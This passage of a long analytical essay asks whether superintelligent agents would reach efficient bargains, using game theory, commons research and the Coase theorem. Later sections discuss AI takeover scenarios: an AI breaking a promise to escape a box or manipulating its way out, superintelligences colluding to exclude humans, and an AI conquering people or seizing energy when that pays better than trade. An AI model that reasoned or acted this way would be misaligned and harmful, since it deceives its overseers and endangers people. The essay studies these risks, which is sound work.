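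Punishment can deter free riding at little cost to the punishers. A lone free rider gets 44, but if each of the other three assigns one point, this drops to 30.8, less than the 32 from contributing. But each of the three would rather save the unit and let the others punish. Purely selfish players who knew which round was the last would not punish anyone in it, so nobody would contribute in it either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. As with honesty in bargaining, people do better here than purely selfish players would. More intelligent agents could do worse than people if they were purely selfish and couldn't bind themselves to punish.

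*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared talking with punishment in a different game. Eight players could put tokens into a safe investment, which paid 5 per token, or into a shared resource, which paid 23 per token at first. Each token put into the resource lowered the return on every token there by 0.25, much as each extra fishing boat reduces the catch of the others. The group gains most over the safe investment with 36 tokens in the resource, when each token returns 14 and the total gain is 36 × (14 − 5) = 324. In the Nash equilibrium, the players put in 64 tokens, each token returns 7, and the total gain is only 64 × (7 − 5) = 128, about 40 per cent of the maximum.

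The table shows how groups did when each player had 25 tokens per round. In some conditions, players could pay a fee to fine another player.

| Condition | Share of the maximum gain | Share after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talking and no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One conversation | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated conversations | 73% | 73% |
| One conversation, and the group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

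Players who could neither talk nor fine each other got 21 per cent of the available gain. They could have reached the equilibrium, which gave 40 per cent, by calculating better, but getting more than that required cooperation. When players could fine each other but not talk, the fines cost them more than they gained, because they had not agreed on a rule to enforce. Groups that talked once and then chose to have fines got 90 per cent of the available gain.

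The option of leaving can also reduce free riding. *Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) reports that people contributed more in a public goods game played once if others could threaten to leave. Letting people choose whether to join had no such effect.

### Commons that people managed well

Elinor Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* discusses common-pool resources, such as fisheries and pastures. Keeping people out of these resources is hard, and what one person takes is no longer there for others. Ostrom spent much of her career studying communities that had prevented overuse without private ownership or government control, though many writers had assumed that one or the other was necessary.

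*Reflections on the Commons* describes the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the early 1970s, its roughly one hundred fishers often fought over the best sites. After a decade of trial and error, the members of the local cooperative settled on a system in which they list the fishing sites every September and draw lots for them. Each boat then moves one site east every day until January, and one site west every day after that, so that all get the same chance at the best sites. Enforcement takes almost no effort, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there to notice if somebody else has taken it.

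The Swiss village of Törbel, described in Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, has had a rule since 1517 that villagers may send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they can feed through the winter. The official who fines violators may keep half of the money. Paying the person who punishes deals with the weakness of punishment in the public goods game.

These communities had hundreds of members at most, who knew one another and expected to stay. Ostrom also described failures, such as the fishery at Bodrum, Turkey, where trawlers and many newcomers competed for the same fish. Humans can therefore get close to the frontier without unusual intelligence, but usually only in small, settled groups. Superintelligent agents might extend such methods to much larger groups if they could monitor everyone with little effort.

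### Olson and Coase on why large groups fail

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups of rational, self-interested people will usually fail to pursue their common interest unless something forces or pays them to. Suppose a flood wall costs 100 and is worth 1,000 in total. If five landowners share the benefit equally, each gains 200, so any one of them would build it alone. With a thousand landowners, each gains only 1, so none would. Trade unions often deal with this problem by making membership compulsory or offering benefits only to members. Olson attributes the failure to incentives and the lack of anyone to enforce contributions. The landowners already reason correctly, so making them more intelligent would not get the wall built.

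Size isn't always decisive, however. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study groups that succeed if a large enough fraction of their members make a personal sacrifice. With the best organisation, the chance of success approaches either certainty or zero as the group grows, depending on how quickly the required fraction falls. They also find that organised groups of limited size can do much better than unorganised ones.

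Ronald Coase's article *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) instead emphasises what economists now call transaction costs. People have to find out who is affected, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps it. Other economists derived the Coase theorem from Coase's examples. In a modern version, bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if everyone's rights are clear and enforced, all parties have complete information and negotiating is free. According to Medema (2020), some economists accept versions of the theorem that others consider demonstrably false.

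In the earlier example of two factories that dump waste in a river, the town could pay them to stop. If the town's loss of 50 were split among a thousand households, each would lose only 0.05, and arranging a joint payment could easily cost more than that. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2020), in *Applications of the Coase Theorem*, point out that coordination problems arise when there are more than two parties. Coase's diagnosis is partly about limited intelligence, since searching and negotiating take time and thought, and partly about enforcement, since somebody has to check compliance. Of the explanations considered here, it gives the most hope that superintelligent agents would do better, because they could probably do this work with far less time and effort.

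### Yudkowsky and Alexander on systems nobody can fix

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about why societies leave problems unsolved when the solutions seem obvious. One of its examples is an intravenous food that American hospitals gave to babies who couldn't digest normally. The soybean oil in the food contributed to fatal liver damage, and a fish-oil product available in Europe seemed much safer, but American hospitals were slow to switch.

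The book gives three reasons for failures like this. The people who decide may not be the ones who benefit. Those who know the answer may be unable to prove it to those who decide. Or a system may be stuck in a bad equilibrium that nobody can leave on their own. For example, researchers might all prefer a new journal to an overpriced one, but anyone who moves first loses the prestige that employers look for. Yudkowsky therefore mainly blames incentives and missing information. Superintelligent agents could find it easier to prove what they know and to arrange for everyone to switch at once. Decision-makers who gain from keeping things as they are would be a harder problem for them.

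In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes how competition can destroy things that all the competitors value. In one example, a lake has a thousand fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms install filters, each earns $700. A farm that then turns its filter off earns $999, while the rest earn $699. Each of the others can also gain $299 by turning off its own filter, and if they all do, earnings fall back to zero.

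Nobody in this story is stupid, and everyone can see what is coming. Alexander blames the incentives that competition creates and the lack of any power that could change them for everyone. Greater intelligence could make matters worse, because smarter competitors could find new ways to trade away something they all value for a competitive advantage. Alexander hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end such competition, which would mean a single ruler rather than an agreement among many agents.

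### Staying out of a deal that costs nothing to negotiate

If transaction costs were the only obstacle, agents that could negotiate instantly and enforce every contract would reach the frontier. Dixit and Olson (1997) argue in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that this reasoning overlooks an earlier decision. If participation is really voluntary, each person first chooses whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain.

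Suppose each of ten households would gain 10 from a flood wall that costs 45. The households that take part always do what is best for them as a group and share the cost equally. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If all ten take part, each pays 4.5 and gains 5.5 overall.
2. If one stays out, the other nine still build the wall, because it is worth 90 to them. The household that stayed out pays nothing and gains 10, so every household would like to be the one outside.
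3. This remains true until only five are left. They pay 9 each and gain 1 each. If one more left, the wall would be worth only 40 to the other four, and they would not build it.
4. It is therefore an equilibrium for exactly five to take part. But everyone would rather be among the five who stay out, as in a game of Chicken with ten drivers.
5. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to take part, since a household that joined alone would achieve nothing.

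If nothing determines which five should join, there is also an equilibrium in which each household joins with the same probability, about 11 per cent, and the wall gets built about once in 400 tries. Two households that had to work together to build a wall would not have this problem, because neither could gain by staying out.

Dixit and Olson also found that very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient equilibrium. In the example, if taking part cost each household just over 1 in time and trouble, the fifth household would lose by joining. Households that made no mistakes would then all stay out, because that would be the only equilibrium, although the wall would leave them 55 better off in total.

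Improving the bargaining can discourage people from taking part. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* (Wakayama and Yamato, 2019) compares efficient procedures with one in which each participant chooses how much to give. In its example, everyone starts with 10 units. Under an efficient procedure, each participant contributes 3 units however many take part. When participants choose for themselves, each contributes about 1.8 units if two take part, and less as the number grows. Joining therefore requires a smaller contribution, and in large groups more people join. If the group is large and the public good valuable enough, people can be better off on average choosing their own contributions than under an efficient procedure.

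Some goods, unlike a wall that protects everyone behind it, can be withheld from people who don't pay, but this may not prevent free riding. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) give the example of two families on an island who want an electricity cable. Each family values a good cable at 24 and a poor one at 20. The good cable costs 32 and the poor one costs 25. If the families buy the good cable together, each gains 8. But family A can refuse to contribute and pay for access later. Family B then buys the poor cable, because it expects to gain 5 from it after family A pays for access, compared with 4 from the good one. Family A keeps half of the 20 that access is worth to it, so it gains 10 instead of 8. The result depends on two assumptions, that family A can ignore all offers until the cable is in place and that it can't make an offer of its own before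 it commits to staying out. Ellingsen and Paltseva regard the second assumption as debatable.

Their later model, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, gives more favourable results for two parties, who reach an efficient deal in every equilibrium that passes their consistency test. With more than two parties and voluntary participation, every such equilibrium is still inefficient in some cases. They suggest that shared ownership of the assets can prevent some free riding, because nobody can then act entirely alone.

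Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, tested Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but again by less than the theory predicted, especially when there were more players. Letting the players talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate on an efficient outcome.

Similar reasoning could also help some AI systems avoid free riding. Ten copies of the same AI could each expect the others to make the same choice it does, and all ten would do better if they all joined than if they all stayed out. Agents that reason differently would need another solution.

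### Contracts that depend on who else signs

Dixit and Olson suggest a form of coercion, much as a government can build a wall and tax everyone who benefits. Alternatively, each household could voluntarily sign a contract to pay 4.5 if all ten sign and nothing otherwise. If the other nine have signed, the last household gains 5.5 by signing and nothing by refusing. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) studies groups that set a minimum number of participants in this way before anyone decides whether to join.

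The threat not to build the wall has to be believable. If one household refuses to contribute, the other nine can still gain 5 each by dropping the contract and building without it. A household that foresees this will refuse. Agents that could read each other's code could bind themselves never to build without the one that refused, and then refusing would no longer benefit it. But as in the commitment race with fewer participants, an agent could also bind itself never to contribute, and the others would have to decide whether to give in.

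Requiring everyone to sign is risky in a large group too. If each party has a 99 per cent chance of signing, a contract among ten takes effect about 90 per cent of the time, while one among a thousand almost never does. Lowering the requirement to 950 signatures would allow for 50 refusals, but then each party could hope to be among the 50 who don't have to contribute.

In the public goods game, a contract can depend on how much people give rather than on how many take part. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) let each member of a coalition propose a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound them all. This brought substantial gains. If all four players have joined and the one with the lowest proposal raises it by one unit, each player pays 1 more and gets back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. Nobody risks giving more than the rest, so even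 a selfish player has a reason to propose the full 20. The method doesn't by itself get people to join the coalition.

Repeated negotiation might persuade free riders to join. *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022) models players who renegotiate any contract that doesn't include everyone. If the negotiations are unlikely to break off, the model has an efficient equilibrium in which everyone joins immediately, because staying out is less attractive when it leads only to another round of talks. Superintelligent agents could perhaps hold many rounds very quickly, but the model would not apply to an agent that could credibly walk away for good.

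### Three firms and no stable deal

Groups of three or more face another difficulty, because some members can leave and make a deal of their own. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen used this to challenge the Coase theorem in 1981. In their example, two polluting factories, A and B, raise the costs of a laundry, C. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, set out the argument with the following profits:

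| Firms that cooperate | Joint profit |
|---|---|
| None | A gets 3,000, B gets 8,000 and C gets 24,000 |
| A and B | 15,000 |
| A and C | 31,000 |
| B and C | 36,000 |
| All three | 40,000 |

The efficient outcome is for both factories to close and for C to pay them out of the 40,000. A split of that money is stable only if no pair could earn more by leaving. A and B must get at least 15,000 between them, A and C at least 31,000, and B and C at least 36,000. These figures add up to 82,000 and count each firm twice, so the three firms together would need 41,000. They have only 40,000, so in every possible split at least one pair could do better on its own. The core is economists' term for the set of splits that no group could improve on by leaving, and here it is empty.

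Suppose the firms agree on 4,750 for A, 9,750 for B and 25,500 for C. B and C have 35,250 between them but could earn 36,000 without A, so they leave and split the extra 750 equally. A is now alone with 3,000. It offers C a deal worth 31,000 to the two of them, which is 2,125 more than they have now. If C accepts and they share the gain, B is left with 8,000. B then makes a better offer to A, which leaves C alone with 24,000, and C goes back to B. While this continues, the firms earn 39,000 in total instead of 40,000. They would earn 35,000 without any cooperation, so they lose 20 per cent of the 5,000 they could gain by cooperating.

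Smarter firms would only find the better offers sooner. The problem also depends on who has which rights. If the law made the factories pay for the damage, they would have to close, because together they could earn 15,000 but would cost the laundry 16,000. This contradicts versions of the Coase theorem in which the assignment of rights doesn't affect the outcome.

Coase replied the same year in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core: A Comment*. He calculated that if the firms kept changing partners and shared each gain equally, A, B and C would average about 4,333, 9,333 and 25,333. All three would be better off with the original agreement, and since they could foresee this, they could include penalties in the contract. A and B would each pay C 10,000 for every period in which they reopened, and C would pay 20,000 to any firm it left out of a separate deal. No pair can gain more than a few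 thousand by leaving, so no firm would break the agreement.

Guzzini and Palestrini show that reputation could have the same effect if each broken contract makes a firm's next one more expensive. Even without penalties or reputation, an empty core doesn't prove that the firms will end up with an inefficient outcome. Ellingsen and Paltseva point out that when a theory has no stable deal, it doesn't predict what will happen.

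Binding contracts stop the cycle only after the firms have signed them. Suppose B and C sign first and share 36,000, leaving A with 3,000. All three can still gain by agreeing to close the factories, because that adds 1,000 to their total. If they divide the extra 1,000 equally, A ends up with about 3,333, compared with 4,750 in the original agreement. The outcome is efficient, but each firm has a reason to rush into a binding deal with one of the others to avoid being left out.

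## When one party is far more intelligent than the other

Most of the reasons to expect superintelligent agents to reach the frontier depend on them being roughly equal, so that each can read the other's code and punish the other for cheating. Humans dealing with a superintelligence could probably do neither. This raises the separate questions of whether a gap in intelligence would keep the two sides below the frontier, and what the weaker side would get if they reached it.

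Reaching the frontier would not necessarily help humans. An outcome in which an AI took everything could be efficient, just as a 100–0 split between two people can be.

### A stronger alternative and a smaller share

The two states dispute a territory worth 100, and war reduces each state's payoff by 10. State A's expected payoff without an agreement rises with its chance of winning. In the last row of the table, A is so far ahead that war reduces its payoff by only 1.

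| A's chance of winning | Value of war to A | Value of war to B | B's share in deals both prefer to war | B's share if they split the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 40–60 | 50 |
| 80% | 70 | 10 | 10–30 | 20 |
| 90% | 80 | 0 | 0–20 | 10 |
| 99% | 98 | −9 | 0–2 | 0 |

In the first three rows, a deal saves the 20 that a war would destroy, so unequal states gain as much from agreeing as equal ones, but B's share gets smaller. In the last row, an equal split of the gain would require B to hand over more than the whole territory, so the best the states can do is give A all of it.

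Peace is also fragile at that point. If A had to spend 3 on guarding the border, it would prefer war even to a deal that gave it the whole territory. War would then be efficient unless B had something else to offer, even though it would leave B with −9.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this kind of model to humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power. He leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger, because as the gap widens, conflict harms the stronger side less and gives it less reason to bargain.

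Even when a deal would help both sides, they need to roughly agree on each side's chance of winning a war to reach it. Suppose A's chance is really 90 per cent but B believes it is 50. A expects 80 from a war and B expects 40, so a deal would have to provide 120 to satisfy both. Goldstein thinks mistakes like this are especially likely between humans and AIs. A score on a test of AI abilities doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from. Humans may also be overconfident, because many doubt that AIs could ever be independent agents.

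A superintelligence might know the odds, but it would still have to convince the humans. If it showed them what it could do, they might find a defence, but if it only described its abilities, they would have to wonder whether it was bluffing.

### Checking in one direction

A superintelligence might be able to tell whether humans will keep a promise, while humans can't tell whether it will. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a party gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 40 if caught. If the AI catches 90 per cent of human cheating, a human who cheats loses 35 on average. If humans catch only 5 per cent of the AI's cheating, the AI gains 7.5 on average. To deter the AI, humans would have to raise its penalty to more than 190, and they might not have the power to impose that.

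If humans are too suspicious to make a deal with a more intelligent AI, the AI loses the benefits of the deal too. An honest AI therefore has a reason to make itself easy to check. Humans may still be unable to distinguish it from a dishonest AI, which has a reason to appear easy to check.

The two sides can sometimes avoid the problem by having the AI go first. Suppose an AI wants computing time and can predict that a hospital will keep its promises. It could hand over the design for a vaccine and collect the computing time once the hospital has tested it. The hospital then doesn't have to predict what the AI will do.

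This works for goods that humans can test. It is less useful if the design could contain a flaw that no human would find. It doesn't work at all for a promise not to attack, because an AI would have to keep that promise indefinitely, whereas it can finish delivering a vaccine.

### Predicting in one direction

Suppose a human plays the earlier game of Chicken against an AI that can predict what the human will do. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If the AI predicts that the human would swerve against a committed opponent, it can commit to driving on and get 7, leaving the human with 2.

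But prediction can also help the human, as in a commitment race. If the AI foresees that the human will never swerve, it does best to swerve, and the human gets 7. A government might benefit in the same way if its constitution forbids a concession and would take years to amend.

Yudkowsky doubts that superintelligent agents would reward this kind of rigidity, because giving in to everyone who can't yield encourages others to make themselves unable to yield. If the AI followed his rule for unfair demands, it would drive on slightly more than one time in seven. The stubborn human would then average just under 6, slightly less than if both had agreed to swerve.

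The rule makes sense against people who chose to be stubborn. If the human could never have done anything else, the AI has nobody to deter, and following the rule only lowers its own average from 2 to about 1.7. So how well rigidity works for humans might depend on whether the AI thinks they chose it. The AI might also have other options, such as persuading the human to swerve.

### Why a party that is losing ground may fight now

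A growing gap in intelligence can cause a war that neither side wants. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. B has an even chance of winning today but will have only a 10 per cent chance in a few years, because A is an AI system that keeps improving. War today is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to B. In a few years, war will be worth 90 − 10 = 80 to A, so A will concede no more than 20. B therefore does better to fight now unless A can credibly promise it at least 40.

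Like the state in the earlier example that was about to become stronger, A would gladly make the promise but would have no reason to keep it later. In this case, B also can't inspect A's code. A may strike first if it realises that B is about to attack.

Limiting A's growth could prevent this war. If A's chance of winning could never rise above 70 per cent, A would expect at most 60 from a later war, so it could concede 40, as much as B can expect from fighting now. Goldstein therefore proposes capping increases in AI capabilities and restricting the use of AIs to improve AIs. B must be able to verify the cap, because otherwise it would be no more credible than a promise.

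Sudden jumps in ability are more dangerous than steady growth. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties may still be able to reach agreements while power shifts continuously. In the example, the amount A can demand rises by 40. If it rose in ten equal steps, A would have to compensate B for only 4 at a time, and B might never have a good moment to fight, though B could still end up with very little. AI development could bring both kinds of change, because more data and computing power improve models fairly predictably overall, but particular abilities can appear abruptly.

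Some deals would change the balance of power. Humans might ask an AI to accept an off-switch, or an AI might ask for the right to improve itself. Compromise is hard in these cases, because even a limited right to self-improvement would make the AI stronger in the next negotiation.

If a war did start, the two sides might also find it harder than humans do to keep it limited. Goldstein uses a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So holding back is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

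Human enemies often settle on limits that each expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or a ban on gas or nuclear weapons. An AI might have no cities, no civilians and nothing to fear from gas, so it could have less to gain from such limits. Its data centres might also be in human cities. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike, for example by separating civilian AIs from military ones or giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica.

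### Would superintelligences leave humans out?

Humans might also face many superintelligences at once. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) considers a world with twenty of them, all with different goals. He expects an equilibrium in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that humans can't take part in agreements that depend on reading the superintelligences' code, because they can't reason reliably about it.

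This explains why humans might be unable to join one kind of agreement, but people make many deals without reading anyone's mind. They put money in banks because the law would punish a bank that kept it. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires that such laws can work for the AIs without covering humans, and that the AIs can together take what humans have without losing much.

Nate Soares argues that agents following logical decision theories cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want. An AI that wants paperclips would cooperate with a copy of itself, but it would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock does the same thing either way. Soares therefore rejects the view that a superintelligence of this kind would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies, which some people have inferred from these agents' ability to cooperate with others that reason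 alike.

Suppose humans have such an AI locked in a box and will let it out only if it promises them half of the resources it goes on to control. If the total is 100, an AI that keeps its promise ends up with 50 and one that breaks it ends up with 100. If humans are equally likely to release both kinds, breaking the promise is twice as profitable. Keeping it is better only if humans are more than twice as likely to release an AI that will keep its promise as one that will break it.

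More generally, the largest share the AI has a reason to pay is

largest share = 1 − (chance of releasing a traitor ÷ chance of releasing an honest AI)

If humans would release an honest AI 90 per cent of the time and a traitor 72 per cent of the time, they can expect at most 20 per cent of the universe. If they can't tell the two apart at all, they can expect nothing. Soares describes someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of getting half the universe and releases the AI because an expected quarter is better than the alternatives. That person is guessing, and would release a traitor as readily as an honest AI.

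In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance. Taking only the opaque box pays more on average than taking both boxes if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, because the $1 million it might contain is so much more than the $1,000 in the other box. Humans who want half of everything need to predict the AI's behaviour much more accurately, because they are asking it to give up so much.

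Soares thinks the humans would face other obstacles. The AI could give its mind a hidden feature that only another superintelligence would notice, and cooperate only with agents able to find it. It could instead make a deal with a rival AI that asked for less than the humans did. The humans would also have to specify what they wanted done with their half, in terms that the AI couldn't satisfy with something worthless. More realistically, Soares expects that the AI would manipulate its way out, or that competing developers would release it before anyone had made a deal.

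Soares argues that anyone who could overcome all of these obstacles would understand AI well enough to build one that wanted good things for humans, and so would not need the deal. The argument seems right for a promise about the whole future, which humans would have to verify by understanding the AI's mind. It is less convincing for the vaccine, because the hospital can test what it receives.

### Colonial powers and faster negotiation

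Daniel Kokotajlo expects humans to be in a position like that of peoples conquered by better-organised groups. A band of hunter-gatherers that raided a farming village might have been astonished when thousands of farmers from other villages paid for an army to come after them. European states fought each other constantly, but still divided much of the world between them more or less peacefully. Kokotajlo imagines a Native American arguing that the laws that kept the peace among Europeans would also protect tribes that signed treaties and relied on the balance of power, a prediction that would have been disastrously wrong.

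These examples support the claim that the strong can cooperate against the weak. They give less support to the idea that the strong reach the Pareto frontier among themselves, since the Europeans went on fighting each other. One participant in the discussion suggested that groups that coordinate better also face harder problems, because their world is larger and more complicated. Kokotajlo wondered whether wars between AIs would at least be less destructive, perhaps because the loser would surrender as soon as its position was hopeless, but was much less confident about this.

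Another writer on AI safety thinks that the speed of negotiation is enough to explain such alliances. For example, two colonial powers that hate each other might both arrive in a tribe's territory, and the tribe might offer one of them help against the other in return for protection. Before the tribe's next meeting, the two powers would have met each other many times. Each would have learned of the offer, used it to bargain and proposed something better. The powers could form an alliance without any loyalty to each other, because they would have many more chances than the tribe to adjust the deal in their own favour.

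Speed could matter a great deal in bargaining. Suppose twenty superintelligences could take resources worth 100 from humans at a total cost of 1, so that each would gain 4.95 from an equal split, but any one of them could protect the humans. If the humans offered one AI 10 for protection, the other nineteen could raise its share to 15 and still have more than 4 each. The humans could then make an offer to one of those nineteen. At least one AI's share must always be 4.95 or less, so if humans could make counteroffers quickly enough, they could always buy protection for 5 and keep 95.

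The humans lose this advantage if the AIs can sign a binding agreement before the humans make their second offer, or if protecting the humans takes several AIs instead of one. If it took ten, the ten with the smallest shares would get up to 49.5 between them, so the humans could have to give up about half of what they had in exchange for protection. Rivalry among superintelligences is therefore most useful to humans when a single defector can stop the others and humans can find one in time.

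### Gradual change and shared laws

Matthew Barnett doubts that AIs will form a perfectly united group while humans still control the world. He expects AIs to get better at coordinating step by step, and some to be better at it than others. On this view, people will probably hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans do. He expects people to see power becoming more concentrated and to be able to respond before the harm is extreme.

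Barnett also expects laws to bind agents with very different amounts of power. Even strong agents usually lose less by working within a legal system than by going to war, and some groups already coordinate much better than others without overthrowing the state. The first human-level AIs will begin in a society that has laws, markets and ways of sharing knowledge.

One reply to Barnett is that gradual progress can still end with AIs that act as a single agent. If Barnett is right, humans would have more time to prepare for that, but they would still need to know what to do when it happens. Humans who see their power declining may also want to fight while they still can.

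In a discussion of Yudkowsky's list, one participant similarly suggested that slowly developing AIs would get used to cooperating with humans under human laws. Another replied that an AI may obey laws only because it is too weak to win. An AI that discovered a weapon capable of killing all humans but not rival AIs could use it, then go on trading or competing with those AIs. If the AIs found a legal system useful, they could agree on a new one.

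Whether the AIs would exclude humans from property protections depends partly on where they could draw the line. If there are AIs at every level of ability, the weakest may worry that they will be excluded next, which would give them a reason to defend everyone's property, including that of humans. But the AIs could also agree to protect only those who can read each other's code. An AI near the bottom could accept that rule without fear if it was confident that it would still meet this requirement in the future. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger if the differences among the AIs are large compared with the gap between the weakest of them and humans.

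### A proposal to give AIs legal rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) examines how law could make peace more attractive to both humans and AIs. It considers AIs that think strategically, have goals that conflict with human goals, and are strong enough to have some chance of winning a conflict with humans. Under current law, the company that made an AI owns it and may delete or retrain it. An AI with its own goals has a reason to resist this, and humans have a reason to stop it. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the AI's payoff first in each cell.

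| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **The AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose humans make the AI work for them instead of destroying it, and the right guarantees the AI 1,500 and leaves humans with 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. Strangely, kinder humans would also be less safe under this arrangement, because an AI they left alone would gain by attacking them.

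A contract not to attack would not solve the problem, because the winner of a war could destroy the courts meant to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs own property, make ordinary contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI could then trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court could handle a breach as it would between two companies. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

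The number of exchanges needed depends on how much the parties care about the future. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. In this model, trade can be worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange.

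Even when trade is worth more, peace isn't guaranteed, because attacking is still the best reply to an attack. If the whole series of exchanges is worth 6,000 to each side, a party should attack when it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83 per cent. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would also help by showing them that humans intend to cooperate.

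There is evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups had similar abilities, and neither could easily do without the other's work.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every right that humans have. A right to improve themselves could cause the kind of power shift that makes humans want to attack. A right to privacy would make an AI's strength harder to estimate, and a right to copy themselves without oversight could let AIs far outnumber humans.

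### When is trading better than taking?

All of this requires humans to have something that AIs want to buy. Humans could sell land or energy at first, but then an AI would have a reason for peace only until it had bought what it wanted. In the long run, humans would have to sell their labor.

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might buy human labor even if they were better than humans at every task. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice still hires her, because doing the taxes herself would cost $500 in lost work. Economists call this Betty's comparative advantage, meaning that she gives up less than Alice would by doing the taxes.

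An AI could be in Alice's position if it was short of computer chips. Suppose it wants only to discover prime numbers. It could use some of its chips to control robots that repair its servers, but then it would find fewer primes. It might prefer to have humans do the repairs in exchange for something else, perhaps a vaccine formula that took it very little computation to produce. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for its chips than repairs.

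The argument fails if human workers use up a resource the AI is short of. Humans need energy to live, though they don't need AI chips. If energy were the scarce resource and the AI could do the repairs with less of it than humans, the AI would do them itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's energy supply and leave humans to starve.

Comparative advantage also doesn't settle whether an AI would rather trade with humans or conquer them. It shows that Alice is better off hiring Betty than ignoring her, but it assumes that Alice can't take Betty's house.

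Suppose human work saves an AI 10 units of resources a year, and the AI gives humans goods that take 2 units to make, so it gains 8 units a year from the trade. If the AI could produce 30 units a year with the land and energy humans use, taking over would gain it 22 units a year more than trading. Even if the war used up 100 units, the AI would recover them in under five years. Trade would be better for the AI only if human work saved it more than 32 units a year, or if conquest used up enough resources to outweigh all the later gains.

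This weakens the argument from repeated trade. In Salib and Goldstein's model, more exchanges favor peace because the gains from trade keep growing while the payoff from a successful attack stays at 5,000. But a victor could keep using the land and energy it seized, so caring more about the future would also make conquest more attractive. Trade keeps its advantage only if humans and AIs produce more together than the AI could produce alone with all the resources.

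Humans are in the strongest position when the AI values their work highly, has little use for the resources they need to live, and would lose a lot in a war with them. An AI that already controls enough robots and power stations to replace humans would have much less reason to trade. Greater intelligence could help it build those replacements sooner and lose less in a war.

Humans could try to keep war very damaging for AIs. Salib and Goldstein mention a device that would automatically destroy things AIs value if they took over. In the last row of the table of wars, B could get at most 2, because A's losses from war were only 1. If such a device raised those losses to 30, war would be worth 69 to A, and B could get up to 31. But B would have to be sure that a much more intelligent opponent couldn't disarm the device, and if it went off by mistake, both sides could end up far below the frontier.

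## What experiments with current AI agents show

Nobody can yet observe how superintelligent agents bargain, so researchers have tested AI agents that run on large language models, which are trained mostly on human writing. If intelligence brings agents closer to the frontier, more capable models should achieve more of the available joint gain. In two-party negotiations they usually do. In groups, and in games where agents can gain by cheating, the results depend more on how the models were trained and whether the agents can make binding agreements than on how capable they are.

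### Negotiations between two agents

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether customer demand was high or low. There was always a deal that would benefit both sides, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, and in theory perfectly rational negotiators would lose almost none of the possible gains.

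In the main test, each model negotiated with a copy of itself 240 times. The table groups the models by how capable they are.

| Models | Share of available gain realised | Share left after the cost of delay | Deals that lost money for one side | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% | 3.25 |
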